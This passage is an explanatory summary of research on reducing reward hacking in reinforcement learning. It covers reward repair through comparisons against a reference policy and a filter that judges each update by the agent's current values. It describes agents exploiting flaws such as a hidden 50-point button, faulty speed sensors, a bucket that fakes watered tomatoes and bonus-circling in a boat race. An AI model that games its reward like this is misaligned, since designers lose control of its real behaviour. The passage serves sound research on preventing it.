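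After two rounds, the repaired rewards produced better policies than every alternative on three of the tasks. On the traffic task, the method matched another that learned a whole reward function from comparisons. By the end, it matched or beat all the alternatives on every task, and its policies always outperformed the reference policy. These results are averages over only three random seeds.

Both the reference policy and the unusual loss seem to matter. In the tomato task, a similar method without comparisons to a reference policy kept exploring the area around the sprinkler and never reached the tomatoes elsewhere. The reference policy watered only three tomatoes. When the researchers kept it but used an ordinary loss, the correction learned to overvalue those three, and the trained policy ignored the rest. With a random reference policy, the method still matched or beat the alternatives,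 so the reference policy doesn't have to be good.

A program, rather than human evaluators, answered the comparisons using the true reward, with some randomness. At 30 seconds per comparison, a person would need about 52 hours for one round of the pandemic task. To choose the learning settings for all the methods, the researchers also used runs from a policy trained on the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have.

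Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The proof assumes that every possible comparison is answered without error, according to how far each run falls short of the best possible behaviour. Even then, the method can miss improvements. Suppose the repaired reward leads to an action that beats the reference policy's action, but a third action would be even better. Every new comparison confirms the current ranking, so nothing prompts the method to try the third action.

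A repaired reward can still become unsafe to optimise. In the insulin task, the policy eventually got worse when it was trained on the repaired reward for longer than during the repair process. In the pandemic and traffic tasks, longer training did no harm.

### Judging an update by current values

Asking people for thousands of comparisons isn't always possible. The method in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) uses the agent's current estimate of what is good to filter the experiences that would change its values, rather than editing the reward function directly.

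The agent keeps a value estimator and a reward model, which here predicts the reward for each action. When an observed reward differs clearly from the prediction, the method makes two copies of the agent. Both train for the same length of time on past experiences, but only one also trains on the new experience. The method then scores both policies with the original reward model and value estimator. It keeps the new experience only if the policy that learned from it scores at least as high as the other. Otherwise it discards the experience and restarts the episode.

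In one test, an agent moves a box by stepping on arrows. Moving the box up earns a point and moving it down loses one. The full version also has a cell that gives 5 points, and the highest-scoring way to keep using that cell moves the box down. An ordinary agent learns to do this. The new method forecasts that learning from the 5 points would lead to a policy that moves the box down. That policy scores poorly under the current estimate, so the agent doesn't learn from those points. In another version, the extra points don't interfere with moving the box up, and the method lets the agent collect them.

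Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on four small grid worlds and three simulated robots, with ten random seeds each. The flaws in the robot tasks included a hidden button worth 50 points and sensors that gave false readings at high speed. Ordinary agents exploited these flaws. By the end of training, agents with the filter scored about as well on the true reward as agents trained on it. Checking experiences made training on the robot tasks take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

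The method needs to forecast training more than one step ahead. When the researchers compared the agent before and after a single training step, the filter did not reliably prevent reward hacking. The policy changes only after the value estimator has begun to favour the hack, and by then the estimate used for the check favours it too. Heavily penalising suspicious experiences also worked less well than discarding them, because the penalties made the filter less reliable by stopping the forecasts from showing where the hack would lead.

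A simple inequality explains what the check can guarantee. Suppose the current estimate is always within ε of a policy's true return. If the method keeps an experience, then

true return with it ≥ estimate with it − ε ≥ estimate without it − ε ≥ true return without it − 2ε

The loss from a single decision is therefore at most 2ε, but the total loss over many decisions could be larger. The value of ε also depends on the true reward, so designers can't calculate it without an audit. Small errors can make ε large. With a discount factor of 0.99, a forecast of 100 steps, an error of 0.1 in each predicted reward and an error of 5 in the value estimate, the upper bound on ε is 8.2, so the bound on the loss from one decision is 16.3. Opryshko and colleagues expect the real losses to be smaller because the same errors affect both policies and partly cancel.

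The trusted input here is a set of early experiences that contain no reward hacking. For the grid worlds, the researchers collected them in versions without the flaw, which a designer could build only after finding it. For the robots, random movements were enough because they rarely triggered the faults. In the box task, 300 steps of safe training prevented hacking in all ten runs, but without any safe training the method did no better than an ordinary agent. One of the grid worlds had a bucket that made every tomato look watered. There, the filter also needed a source of information that the agent couldn't corrupt, because it worked only when its forecasts tracked the tomatoes' real condition.

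The usual alternative is to penalise a policy for moving away from a safe one. The researchers checked whether any penalty weight in the grid worlds would rank the best honest policy above both the safe policy and the hacking one. In a task about collecting diamonds instead of rocks, no such weight existed for any of the ten seeds. In a task with a supervisor who was sometimes absent, one existed for 40 to 100 per cent of seeds, depending on how they measured distance and constructed the policies.

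The filter can't help when the agent's values are already wrong. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of a boat-racing game in which an agent circles to collect bonuses instead of finishing the race. If the reward model has learned to score bonuses highly, a policy that collects more of them will pass the filter. The heat pump's critic has the same problem, because all five edits would pass if judged by a forecast based on its preference for a low V.
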